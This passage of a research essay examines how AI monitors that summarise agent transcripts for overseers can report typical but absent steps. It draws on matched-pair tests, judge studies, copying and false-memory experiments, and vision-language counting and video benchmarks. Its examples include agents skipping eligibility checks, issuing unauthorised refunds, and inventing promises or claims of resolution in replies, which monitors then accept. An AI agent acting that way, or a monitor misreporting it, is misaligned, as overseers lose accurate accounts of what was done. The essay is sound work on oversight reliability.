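Errors about retractions are also hard to classify, because they can come from a schema or from a general weakness in handling corrections. In Fox and colleagues' census of scribes, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as delivered care. Chu found a similar error in agents' summaries, some of which treated an approval as valid after the approver had withdrawn it. Both errors fit a schema, since decisions usually stand. To separate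 the two causes, a test can have an agent propose something bizarre and then withdraw it. A monitor that generally mishandles retractions will report the bizarre act, whereas a schema-driven monitor should be more likely to report the withdrawal.

Expectations can also come from the monitor's instructions. Chu checked summaries by two small open-weight models against a ledger of what the agent could do, and found that 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's stated a restriction that the ledger contradicted. The agents' instructions had included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on tasks held back for testing. By the same logic, a monitor told to look for sabotage might fill gaps with what saboteurs usually do. Its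 report would match a typical attack too closely and make an ordinary refund look stranger than it was.

### Matched pairs and a measure

One false report of an eligibility check fits nearly all of these explanations. The monitor may write that sentence in every report, or it may have made a one-off mistake. Impressions from many reports are not much better evidence. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital trial in which staff noticed that an AI scribe had a "tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features". That is very close to the definition of a schema-driven error, but the finding comes from a survey with 43 respondents, and most patients with a diagnosis do have its typical features.

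A better test uses matched pairs: two records that are identical except that one contains the usual event and the other an unusual one. Here, one transcript includes the eligibility check and the other doesn't. The monitor reports on each separately, without knowing that the other exists. Any consistent difference between the reports must come from the edit. (Tests of image models with altered photographs rest on the same principle.)

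The measure is then

D = (share of reports that mention the step when it occurred) − (share that mention it when the experimenter has removed it).

For example, if a monitor reports on 100 pairs and mentions the check in 98 reports on intact runs and 30 reports on edited ones, D is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that writes "the agent confirmed eligibility" whatever the transcript contains would score 0.

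Ordinary accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose agents skip the check in 100 of 10,000 refunds. The monitor with a D of 0.68 describes the check correctly in 9,702 of the normal runs and avoids the false claim in 70 of the runs where the check was skipped, so it is right 97.7% of the time. The monitor that always reports that the check was done is right 99% of the time, even though it never detects a skipped check.

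D has two limitations. It counts silence as a correct response to a skipped check, although an overseer needs the report to say that the check is missing, so experimenters should count explicit statements separately. It also doesn't show why the monitor made the 30 false claims. To find out, experimenters need the comparison from the word-list test. If only one of the same 100 reports on edited runs mentions a phone call to the customer that never took place, random invention accounts for about one of the 30 false claims. If 25 reports mention such a call, random invention accounts for about 25 of the false claims, and typicality explains few of them.

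### The trajectory-judge study

The closest published test, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), also concerns refunds. It was published in September and later extended. It simulates a support desk whose correct procedure has the same six steps as the shop's, except that the agent passes ineligible requests to a person. Like a real payment tool, the simulated one issues a refund whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the rest so that the tool results stayed consistent. The correct run from which a faulty run was made is called its *clean parent*.

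The judges were models that decided whether a run was faulty. The main one was Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a single workstation. In one condition it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In another it read the whole run and was told to check each step. Mohammadi reports *recall*, the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged, and *paired discrimination*, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean parents. Paired discrimination applies the same idea as D to verdicts.

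| Fault | Recall, reply only | Paired, reply only | Recall, every step | Paired, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
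| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the reply cannot detect them. Its recall on them was still 34% to 76%, because it flagged many runs whether or not they were faulty. It flagged 13 of 17 correct, ordinary full-price refunds, and it gave each faulty run the same verdict as its clean parent. Recall was higher for skipped checks than for invented product codes only because Mohammadi could insert a skipped check only in runs that ended in a refund, and the judge flagged refunds often. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October on newer software, recall on these four faults dropped to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

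When given the whole run and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults, including all 50 skipped eligibility checks, and none of the 100 clean runs. This is evidence against a strong bias towards the script. But the test was easy, because the runs were about six steps long and the prompt set out the procedure and listed the possible faults, with "refunding without confirming eligibility" as an example. A monitor that has to report on a long run in its own words gets much less help.

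The invented promises are more worrying. The judge caught only nine of 50, which were all eight runs with a promised voucher and one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. In one run the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave a confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The judge may have deferred to the agent, or it may have found such promises normal for a support desk. But a voucher is just as normal, and the judge caught those. The experiment also didn't vary how typical the promises were.

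Mohammadi also tried showing the judge every step while asking it to assess only the reply. Paired discrimination on the four hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still caught every skipped check, but it caught only six of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. So a monitor's reports may depend on its task as well as on what it can read. The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

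These results cover verdicts from two small models. The step-checking judge detected 257 faults but named the wrong type for 74 of them, although some of its answers were defensible. It also did worse on errors that Mohammadi had not planted. When Qwen handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of them stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same October session. In the seven runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request.

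Ghafouri's hospital study, published in November, used the same method with six models and 416 faulty runs. In 38 of these runs, the agent ordered treatment or tests without a required laboratory check, and the models flagged 95% of those runs on average. But paired discrimination for faults involving missing steps or misused evidence was between 0.45 and 0.74, which implies that the models also flagged at least a fifth of the clean parents of those 38 runs. Recall alone would have made the models look much better at noticing a missing step than they were.

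### An experiment on written reports

To test this directly, researchers would ask a monitor to tell an overseer what happened, then score the report instead of a verdict. Mohammadi's data would allow an easy pilot, because the release includes the judges' written reasons. Researchers could check how often these reasons mention an eligibility check that did not take place. But the judges were looking for faults, so a proper test needs new reports.

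The experimenter would first count what agents do in several thousand ordinary runs to establish which events are typical, then build matched pairs for all six forms of the error. Each pair needs careful checking, because a removed step can leave traces elsewhere, such as a later message that calls the order eligible. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they deleted facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed their checks. The set should also include harmless edits, as Ghafouri's did, to show how much reports change when nothing important has changed.

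The monitors should be models of the kind that companies actually use, with a neutral instruction to describe the run and no list of possible faults. The experimenter would then vary one thing at a time:

- the length of the transcript, from a few steps to several hours of work;
- the agent's own account, which could be accurate, false or absent;
- the typicality of the removed step, with equally absent but unusual steps as a control;
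- the seriousness of the oddity, to separate expectation from deliberate concealment.

The people or models scoring the reports would not know which version each report describes. For each event, they would answer the same question: does the report state that it happened, state that it didn't, or leave it out? Scorers have to apply the same standard to every report. In the scribe census, when Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instructions, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. An effect that large could easily hide the difference between two monitors.

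If the monitor's expectations cause the errors, false reports should be more common for typical steps than for unusual ones, and the gap should remain when the agent's account is absent and the oddity is harmless. If the gap disappears when the account is removed, deference to the agent better explains it. Finding no false reports would be reassuring only in a large sample. With none in 100 edited runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, compared with about 0.4% for none in 1,000.

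## How expectation can outweigh a record the model can still read

The comparison between eyewitnesses and AI monitors has an obvious weakness, because a monitor does not have to remember what happened. The transcript is in its *context*, the text a language model can draw on while it writes, so the monitor can consult the transcript at every word of its report.

This objection depends on four premises:

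1. Schemas distort testimony because memories fade and people have to rebuild them.
2. A transcript does not fade while the monitor reads it.
3. A language model can copy accurately from its context.
4. Writing a report mostly consists of copying from the record.

If all four are true, eyewitness errors reveal very little about monitors.

Witnesses make mistakes partly because their memory fades. But a schema can also shape how they interpret an event as they watch it, as in Tuckey and Brewer's study of an ambiguous robbery, and make them more willing to report typical details. Both effects could occur even when the record is still available to read.

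A transcript does not fade for a monitor that reads all of it, but some systems search long records instead of reading them. They convert each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieve the passages closest to the query. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) applies the word-list test for false memories to embeddings alone. A threshold strict enough to reject every unrelated word still accepted 58% of the theme words missing from the lists, close to the roughly 55% that people falsely remember. A monitor that searched this way for a record of an eligibility check might instead retrieve a passage about the eligibility rules.

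Models copy short texts very well. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that six open-weight models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, compared with about seven for people.

Long, repetitive texts are much harder to copy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols and to reformat lists of 200 to 500 measurements. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs that were well within their capacity. Their accuracy often fell far below 50% on longer inputs, and it also fell as inputs became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a model finds its place partly by matching the last few symbols against similar stretches of the input,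 so it can easily end up in the wrong stretch when there are many similar ones.

These copying errors don't depend on world knowledge, but they could still make a report more typical than the events it describes, as schema-driven errors do. For example, a transcript might contain 100 nearly identical refunds, with the eligibility check skipped in only one. If the monitor loses its place and describes a neighbouring refund instead of that one, it will report that the agent did the check.

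The premise that reports are mostly copied is the weakest of the four, because a monitor selects, paraphrases and draws inferences when it writes a report. The transcript may not contain the sentence "the agent confirmed that the order was eligible" or the correct alternative, "the agent did not check". The monitor can quote a tool call, but it has no text to quote for a step that did not happen.

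### How a model combines training and context

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Training affects these probabilities through the model's parameters, billions of fixed numbers that reflect regularities in the training text, including how refunds normally go. The transcript affects them through *attention*, an operation that compares the current position with earlier ones and draws information from those that match best.

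Unless the model reasons in writing first, it doesn't establish the facts in a separate stage before describing them. Its training and the context both influence each word it writes. When a monitor has written "The agent confirmed that the", its training and the five normal steps in the transcript both favour "order was eligible" as the continuation. The only evidence against that continuation is a gap between two of those steps.

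Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, managed to separate the two influences for a very simple kind of expectation, namely how common each token is in general. They found that a model's probability for the next token *w* is approximately

P(*w* | context) ∝ p(*w*)^λ × L(*w*)

Here p(*w*) is the token's overall frequency in the training text, L(*w*) is the support it gets from the context, and λ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency. At λ = 1 frequency has its full effect, and at λ = 0 it has none.

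Liu and colleagues tracked λ through whole passages in Llama models. It began high and fell as coherent text accumulated, but it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so the fall depends on the context being informative, not just long. Larger models generally had a lower λ, as did reasoning models compared with the models they were built from. Reducing λ artificially improved a small model's results on maths problems, which suggests that λ influences what the model writes.

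This work shows that a model can have informative text in its input and still give some weight to what was common in training. But token frequency is much cruder than a script for refunds, and the work does not show that models handle scripts in the same way.

### Prior odds and the strength of the evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a reader should combine an expectation with evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

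The *prior odds* are how much more likely the usual event is than the unusual one before the reader looks at the record. The *likelihood ratio* is how much better the evidence fits the usual event than the unusual one. On a Bayesian account of memory, people reconstruct an event by combining general knowledge (the prior) with a memory trace (the evidence), so the weaker the trace, the more typical the reconstruction.

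If agents check eligibility in 98 of every 100 refunds, the prior odds that an agent checked are 49 to 1. Suppose a monitor reads a run in which the agent skipped the check, and the evidence it extracts favours a skipped check by 20 to 1. The posterior odds are 49 ÷ 20, or 2.45 to 1, so the monitor should still think there is about a 71% chance that the agent checked. The two possibilities become equally likely when the evidence favours a skipped check by 49 to 1, and at 1,000 to 1 the chance that the agent checked falls to about 5%.

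The ratio is only 20 to 1, even when the transcript plainly contains no check, because the monitor has to rely on its own reading and may overlook things. Suppose it misses one in 20 of the checks that agents carry out and never sees a check that isn't there. Out of 10,000 refunds, 9,800 include a check, and the monitor misses 490 of them. It also finds no check in the 200 runs that lack one. So it finds no check in 690 runs, and 490 of those, or 71%, did include one.

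The better guess is therefore that the agent checked, but if the monitor reports only this guess, the overseer won't know that the monitor found no check.

Access to the record helps because the monitor can read it again. If a second reading missed checks independently of the first, the two together would miss only one check in 400. Finding no check in either reading would then be 400 to 1 evidence against the agent having checked, and the probability that it had would fall to 11%. In practice the same model will probably miss some of the same checks both times, so the improvement would be smaller.

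A complete transcript usually contains almost conclusive evidence, but some of that evidence may not affect what the monitor writes. Some records are ambiguous. For example, a tool call named "validate_order" might compare dates, or it might only confirm that the order number has the right format. In a long transcript, the relevant lines are mixed in with thousands of others, and the monitor may give them little attention because they look like everything around them. If the monitor works from a summary, those lines may be missing altogether.

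Two different failures can produce the same false sentence. In an *encoding failure*, the model never represents the detail, so the evidence is effectively 1 to 1 and the 98% expectation is unchanged. In a *prior override*, the model represents the detail, but expectation outweighs it. Researchers usually can't tell from the monitor's report which failure happened. They have to examine the model's internal activity, as some have done with models that describe videos.

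### Memory tests on language models

Models mostly do well on the word-list test, which suggests that they don't reconstruct short records the way people do. De Langis and colleagues gave six models 12 lists and then asked about individual words, using 30 versions of the prompt. The larger models correctly rejected 99% to 100% of the missing theme words, which fit a list's theme but weren't on the list. Among the smaller models, Gemma 9B correctly rejected 80% of these words and 100% of unrelated missing words, while Llama 8B correctly rejected 93% of the theme words. People wrongly accept the theme words about 70% of the time.

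Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, did find a small effect in GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The model was given 120 words from eight lists and later recognised all of them, but it also accepted 11.4% of the theme words missing from the lists, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted none of the theme words. So larger models were not consistently less vulnerable to this error across the two studies, but every model did much better than people.

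These results support the objection. When the record is a few word lists and the question is about a single word, a related idea rarely causes a false report.

Models did much worse when Cao and colleagues tested whether they could recognize which items had been paired. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 facts, each placing an object in a location. The names were made up, so the model could not have learned about them in training. Some objects and locations appeared in only one fact, others in as many as 20. The model then had to say whether particular pairs had been on the list. Half of the pairs were genuine, and the other half recombined objects and locations from different facts.

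GPT-4.1 recognised 97.0% of the genuine pairs when each name appeared in one fact, and 98.8% when each appeared in 20. Over the same range, the share of recombined pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. On average, its odds against a recombined pair fell from about 110 to 1 to roughly even. The model still had strong evidence that the object and the location had each appeared, but much less evidence about whether they were paired.

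False acceptances also rose as the test went on, from 12.7% in the first group of questions to 64.9% in the last, while recognition of genuine pairs again hardly changed. Because the model's context grew with every question, Cao and colleagues could not separate the effect of context length from that of a question's position in the test.

This experiment shows how a schema could decide a model's answer, although it doesn't involve one, because made-up objects have no usual locations. If a model is unsure which of two familiar pairings occurred, even a mild expectation can determine which one it reports. Similarly, people in Lew and Howe's study remembered the teapot but put it back on the work surface. A monitor faces a similar task when one agent handles 20 orders for 20 customers and the monitor has to report who received which refund.

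### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

Another group of experiments sets a model's learned knowledge against its context. Researchers ask the model a question without any supporting text, then ask it again with text that contradicts its answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies this method to programming and sorts the new replies into those that repeat the learned answer, those that follow the text and those that do neither.

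*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports very different results from two earlier studies. Models ignored the text about 47% of the time in a 2021 study but followed it about 96% of the time in a 2024 study. The 2021 study replaced a name in an existing passage and left the rest consistent with the original name, while the 2024 study used passages written to support the new answer throughout. A transcript with a skipped check is a little like the edited passage, because everything around the gap fits a normal refund.

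Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, with a single sentence giving the wrong answer. These are the results for two of them:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the text | GPT-5.5 followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence comes before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| The model has already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% |
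| The same, for the best-known subjects only | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% |

A monitor's situation is usually closest to the first and fourth rows, which is reassuring. But a monitor that reads a transcript in stages may write early on that the run is a routine refund, then read something that contradicts this. The second and third rows suggest that this early judgment could matter, especially if the expectation is strong.

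The near-perfect results may also depend on how easy the task was, since the model could answer by copying one name. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They first tested what each of six models believed, then supplied passages that agreed with or contradicted it. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

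Contradicting the models' beliefs had little effect when they only had to extract a sentence from the passage. But when answering took some paraphrase or inference, every model did worse on passages that contradicted its beliefs, even though it was told to ignore what it knew. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its beliefs. A monitor's report involves the same kind of paraphrase and inference, so a model that extracts sentences perfectly can still write an inaccurate report.

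Sun and colleagues found related errors when a model graded other models' answers. GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer about treating toothache at home matched the correct answer for a given passage. The passage recommended motor oil, and the answer repeated this. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong, partly because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to compare two texts. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90).

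All of these conflicts concern specific facts. A model may have read hundreds of times who directed a famous film, but it has never read that this agent checked this order and has only a general expectation that agents do. That expectation may be easier to overcome than a memorised fact, so the percentages don't apply directly to monitors.

### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Altered puzzles are closer to the monitor's problem, because the solver has to notice that a familiar pattern does not quite apply. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the dates add up without a trick, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles.

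Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. The models often gave a clever answer when the obvious one was correct. Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models could recite each original riddle from its opening words. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong. One would expect this if prior knowledge outweighed the text.

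The texts were only a sentence or two long, so the models are very unlikely to have lost track of them. But each cowboy riddle ends by asking how this is possible, which suggests a trick even when there isn't one. The models were also asked to solve the riddles rather than describe them, so a model that gave the horse answer might still have correctly reported that the cowboy left on Monday. None of the models used extended reasoning, though monitors can.

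Reasoning seems to help in general. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 25 famous puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but often gave the stock solution to an altered puzzle. Prompting them to work through the puzzle in a structured way improved their results, but they still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

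But reasoning can also help a model explain away a detail that doesn't fit. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which asks how fast a population of rabbits grows, in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model that did not reason first correctly concluded that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and returned to the usual solution. It had clearly registered the infertility, so its expectation of the usual puzzle seems to have overridden what it read. A monitor could similarly decide that an eligibility check missing from the log must have taken place elsewhere.

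### Filling gaps in a text

The closest evidence on gaps comes from rules for grading eye disease. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) found that published rules give some combinations of symptoms no grade and others more than one. Human graders, without noticing, choose whichever grade seems sensible. Rovai and Rovai call this a silent repair, and tested whether language models do it too.

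Each model read the rules and a description of an eye, and could answer with a grade, "none" or "several". Thirteen of the test items fell into a gap and 27 matched more than one grade. In one version of the prompt, the model had to apply the text exactly as written. In the other, it took the role of an experienced grader. The table shows how often each model gave a single grade when the rules did not support one:

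| Model | Reasoning | Gaps repaired: literal / grader (of 13) | Overlaps repaired: literal / grader (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | off | 12 / 11 | 22 / 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | on | 5 / 8 | 7 / 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 12 / 13 | 25 / 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 10 / 11 | 21 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | on | 2 / 5 | 9 / 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on | 0 / 0 | 6 / 13 |

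Without reasoning, Qwen and Haiku repaired nearly every gap, even though they had the whole text, were told to read it literally and could answer "none". They also got most or all of the ordinary items right, so they could apply the rules when the rules gave an answer. Reasoning reduced the repairs a lot in Qwen but only slightly in Haiku.

The role in the prompt significantly affected how often the two strongest models made silent repairs. Sonnet made 11 when reading literally and 23 as an experienced grader, while Opus made 6 and 13, respectively. Some repairs may be reasonable for an experienced grader, who knows what the rules are meant to achieve, but they would not be reasonable in a monitor's report. Telling a monitor to act as a seasoned fraud investigator might similarly make it more likely to fill in a missing step, although this experiment tested rules, not records of events.

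Opus never filled a gap under either prompt, and a gap is the closest equivalent here to a skipped eligibility check. This is evidence against the idea that every model will fill in what is missing. But with only 13 gaps, the true rate at which Opus fills them could still be as high as 25%. Each item was also far shorter than the transcript of an agent that has worked for several hours.

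## Reports from screenshots and video

Many agents use a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. Their transcripts consist largely of screenshots, so a monitor has to interpret images to report what happened. Some software also logs the text on each page, but these logs leave out photographs, colours and layout.

Tests with pictures and films come closest to the eyewitness experiments with a real office and a filmed robbery, because the researchers know exactly what there was to see. Unlike the people in those experiments, the model still has the picture in its context while it answers, so any errors can't come from forgetting.

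The models in these tests are *vision-language models*. A vision encoder turns small patches of an image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the question. Encoding failures arise in the vision encoder, and prior overrides arise in the language model.

### Animals with the wrong number of legs

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini how many legs each animal had, and on average the models got 2.12% of the answers right. The models had made no mistakes on a set of normal pictures, so they had learned the usual counts.

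The researchers did the same with logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Across all seven kinds of picture, the models answered 17% of the questions correctly and gave the answer the researchers had predicted from the usual version 76% of the time. People who took the test under a time limit had an accuracy between about 45% and 96%.

The grids don't depend on knowledge of the world. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models described that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern around it, so the expectation came from the picture itself. A monitor that reads 100 nearly identical refund screens might form a similar expectation about the next one, even without prior knowledge of refunds.

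Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested the same idea with newer models and better controls. They made 554 matched pairs of images that differed in a single countable part, such as a rabbit's ears. They kept most counts small so counting itself would not be difficult. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, as well as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

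The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores use the majority answer of 25 people per image, so one person would probably do a little worse. On the altered images, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time, so the usual count accounts for 77% of the errors. The questions were multiple choice, which might have led the models to choose the usual count more often, but it still accounted for about 74% of the errors when they had to supply their own number.

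The measure D from the section on matched pairs also applies here. The models gave the usual count for 91.6% of normal images and 39.1% of altered ones, so D is 0.525, about halfway between ignoring the picture and reading it perfectly. Accuracy on normal images is a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on the normal images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%.

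The models made more errors when parts were missing than when parts were added. When the researchers removed a part, for instance by showing a four-legged animal with three legs, the models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added parts. This suggests that a monitor could overlook a skipped eligibility check.

Recognising the subject seems to trigger the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered images, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Alzahrani and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by the same amount. Letting four of the open-weight models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Reasoning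 was off in the main test, so the two commercial models may be capable of higher scores.

### Videos that run backwards or skip a step

An agent's overseer mostly wants to know what the agent did and in what order, and a still image can't test whether a model reports this correctly. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) used altered videos in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They tested 12 models on their benchmark, REVEAL: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-nano, eight models from the Qwen family and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

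Some of the videos run in reverse. In one, a melted candle re-forms, but a model described it as melting normally. The researchers altered other videos either spatially, such as by inserting an object or changing a colour, or temporally, such as by shuffling frames or cutting several seconds. They also removed a whole step from some videos, presented them as complete, and asked models to choose the correct sequence of actions from four options.

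| | Spatial oddities found | Temporal oddities found | Correct sequence chosen, one step removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 97.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4% | 3.1% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% | 32% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good as people at finding things that looked wrong, but it missed most cases where events happened in the wrong order or an expected event didn't happen. The largest Qwen2.5 model found about three times as many spatial oddities as the smallest, but no more temporal ones.

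I don't think expectation explains this whole gap. The open-weight models received only 64 frames of each video, so a short disturbance could fall between frames. Cuts are also normal in edited video, so a viewer may not think one is worth mentioning.

The videos with a missing step provide better evidence, because Sethuraman and colleagues also asked for a written summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence 70% of the time, but only 38% of its summaries were free of invented content. For people, the figures were 82% and 78%. A monitor that answers an overseer's specific questions well may therefore still write a misleading report.

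There are two reasons to be careful with the 38%. The scoring model rejected any content that the video didn't show, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the missing step. The missing step also happened when the original video was filmed, so a model that mentions it misdescribes the video it was given but reports something that took place, much as Bower's readers filled in steps that a story had left out.

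Cooking videos with their steps in the wrong order avoid this second problem. The researchers asked which step came first, which came last, or what the whole order was, in wording that suggested the usual sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.1% of the time and people 94.9%, while the other models scored between 14% and 25%. The test also included blank and unrelated videos. Across all three kinds, 56% to 70% of each model's errors matched the usual procedure, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. For most of the entirely black ten-second videos, Gemini gave the usual procedure or some other definite answer, and it correctly declined to answer for only 9.3%. The wording of the questions clearly contributed to these errors, along with the models' expectations.

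Suggestion also had a large effect in another REVEAL test. When a user who claimed to be a video expert made a false statement about a video, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected it 78.9% of the time, but the ten other models rejected such statements less than half the time. Sethuraman and colleagues didn't include true statements for comparison, so the models may simply agree with most statements. Either way, a monitor that reads a screen recording alongside the agent's confident account would be at risk of accepting a false account.

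### Where the evidence disappears inside the model

To distinguish encoding failures from prior overrides, Sethuraman and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If a probe can tell forward from reversed videos, the model has encoded the direction of time in an easily readable form.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe on the vision encoder's output distinguished forward from reversed videos 73.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probe accuracy was 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, 51.4% at layer 18 and 53.0% at layer 26. The encoder's output contained the direction, but the language model lost it before forming an answer. Sethuraman and colleagues classify this as a prior override.

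The result was quite different for camera movements, such as zooming in or panning left. The probe scored 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% in the language model, with four options and a chance rate of 25%. This is an encoding failure, because the encoder captured little information about the movement in the first place. A better prompt might recover a detail that the language model receives but doesn't use, but it can't recover one that never reached the model.

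Models also failed to combine information from successive frames. When the researchers spread each scene over several frames, with about a fifth of it visible in each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 74% to 8%, while people kept 97% of their correct answers. In a related test with still images, showing four pieces of a picture side by side instead of one after another raised Gemini's accuracy from 40% to 76%. This may matter for monitors because the only evidence that an agent deleted a file may be a difference between two screenshots.

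The internal evidence is limited. It all comes from Qwen models, and the researchers ran the encoder-to-output probes on only two of their five tests. Outsiders can't examine Gemini or GPT-5-nano this way. The probes on the encoder and on the language model also used different inputs, so only the decline within the language model rests on a fair comparison.

I think the argument has another gap. The probe shows that the model lost the direction of time, but not that expectation caused the loss. The model might lose it in every video, including ones that look equally normal in both directions, such as a ball rolling across a table. Comparing such videos with the melting candle would help. If the signal faded equally in both kinds of video, the model would just be bad at keeping track of direction, and would describe the usual direction by default.

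The counting studies add some support for overrides. Vo and colleagues found that probes on vision encoders could predict the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that, in two small models, attention to the altered part of the image was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. Artificially boosting this attention in the 14 open-weight models raised accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points, even with the best settings for each model. So the models had some evidence that they weren't using, but this intervention recovered little of it.

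Weak perception and expectation can also work together. REVEAL included driving videos in which the car changed lanes. The models, which were poor at registering camera movement, repeatedly stated that the car had stayed in its lane. The root of the error was probably perceptual, but the sentence that came out described what cars usually do. An overseer would receive a schema-driven report either way. (On the Bayesian account, this is what a reader with no useful evidence should guess, though not what it should report as seen.)

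### Do errors increase with typicality?

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten open video models of 7 to 8 billion parameters falsely report an absent action more often when it is more typical of the scene. They counted how often each action accompanies a given object or setting in a large collection of home videos, then asked the models about actions that a clip didn't show.

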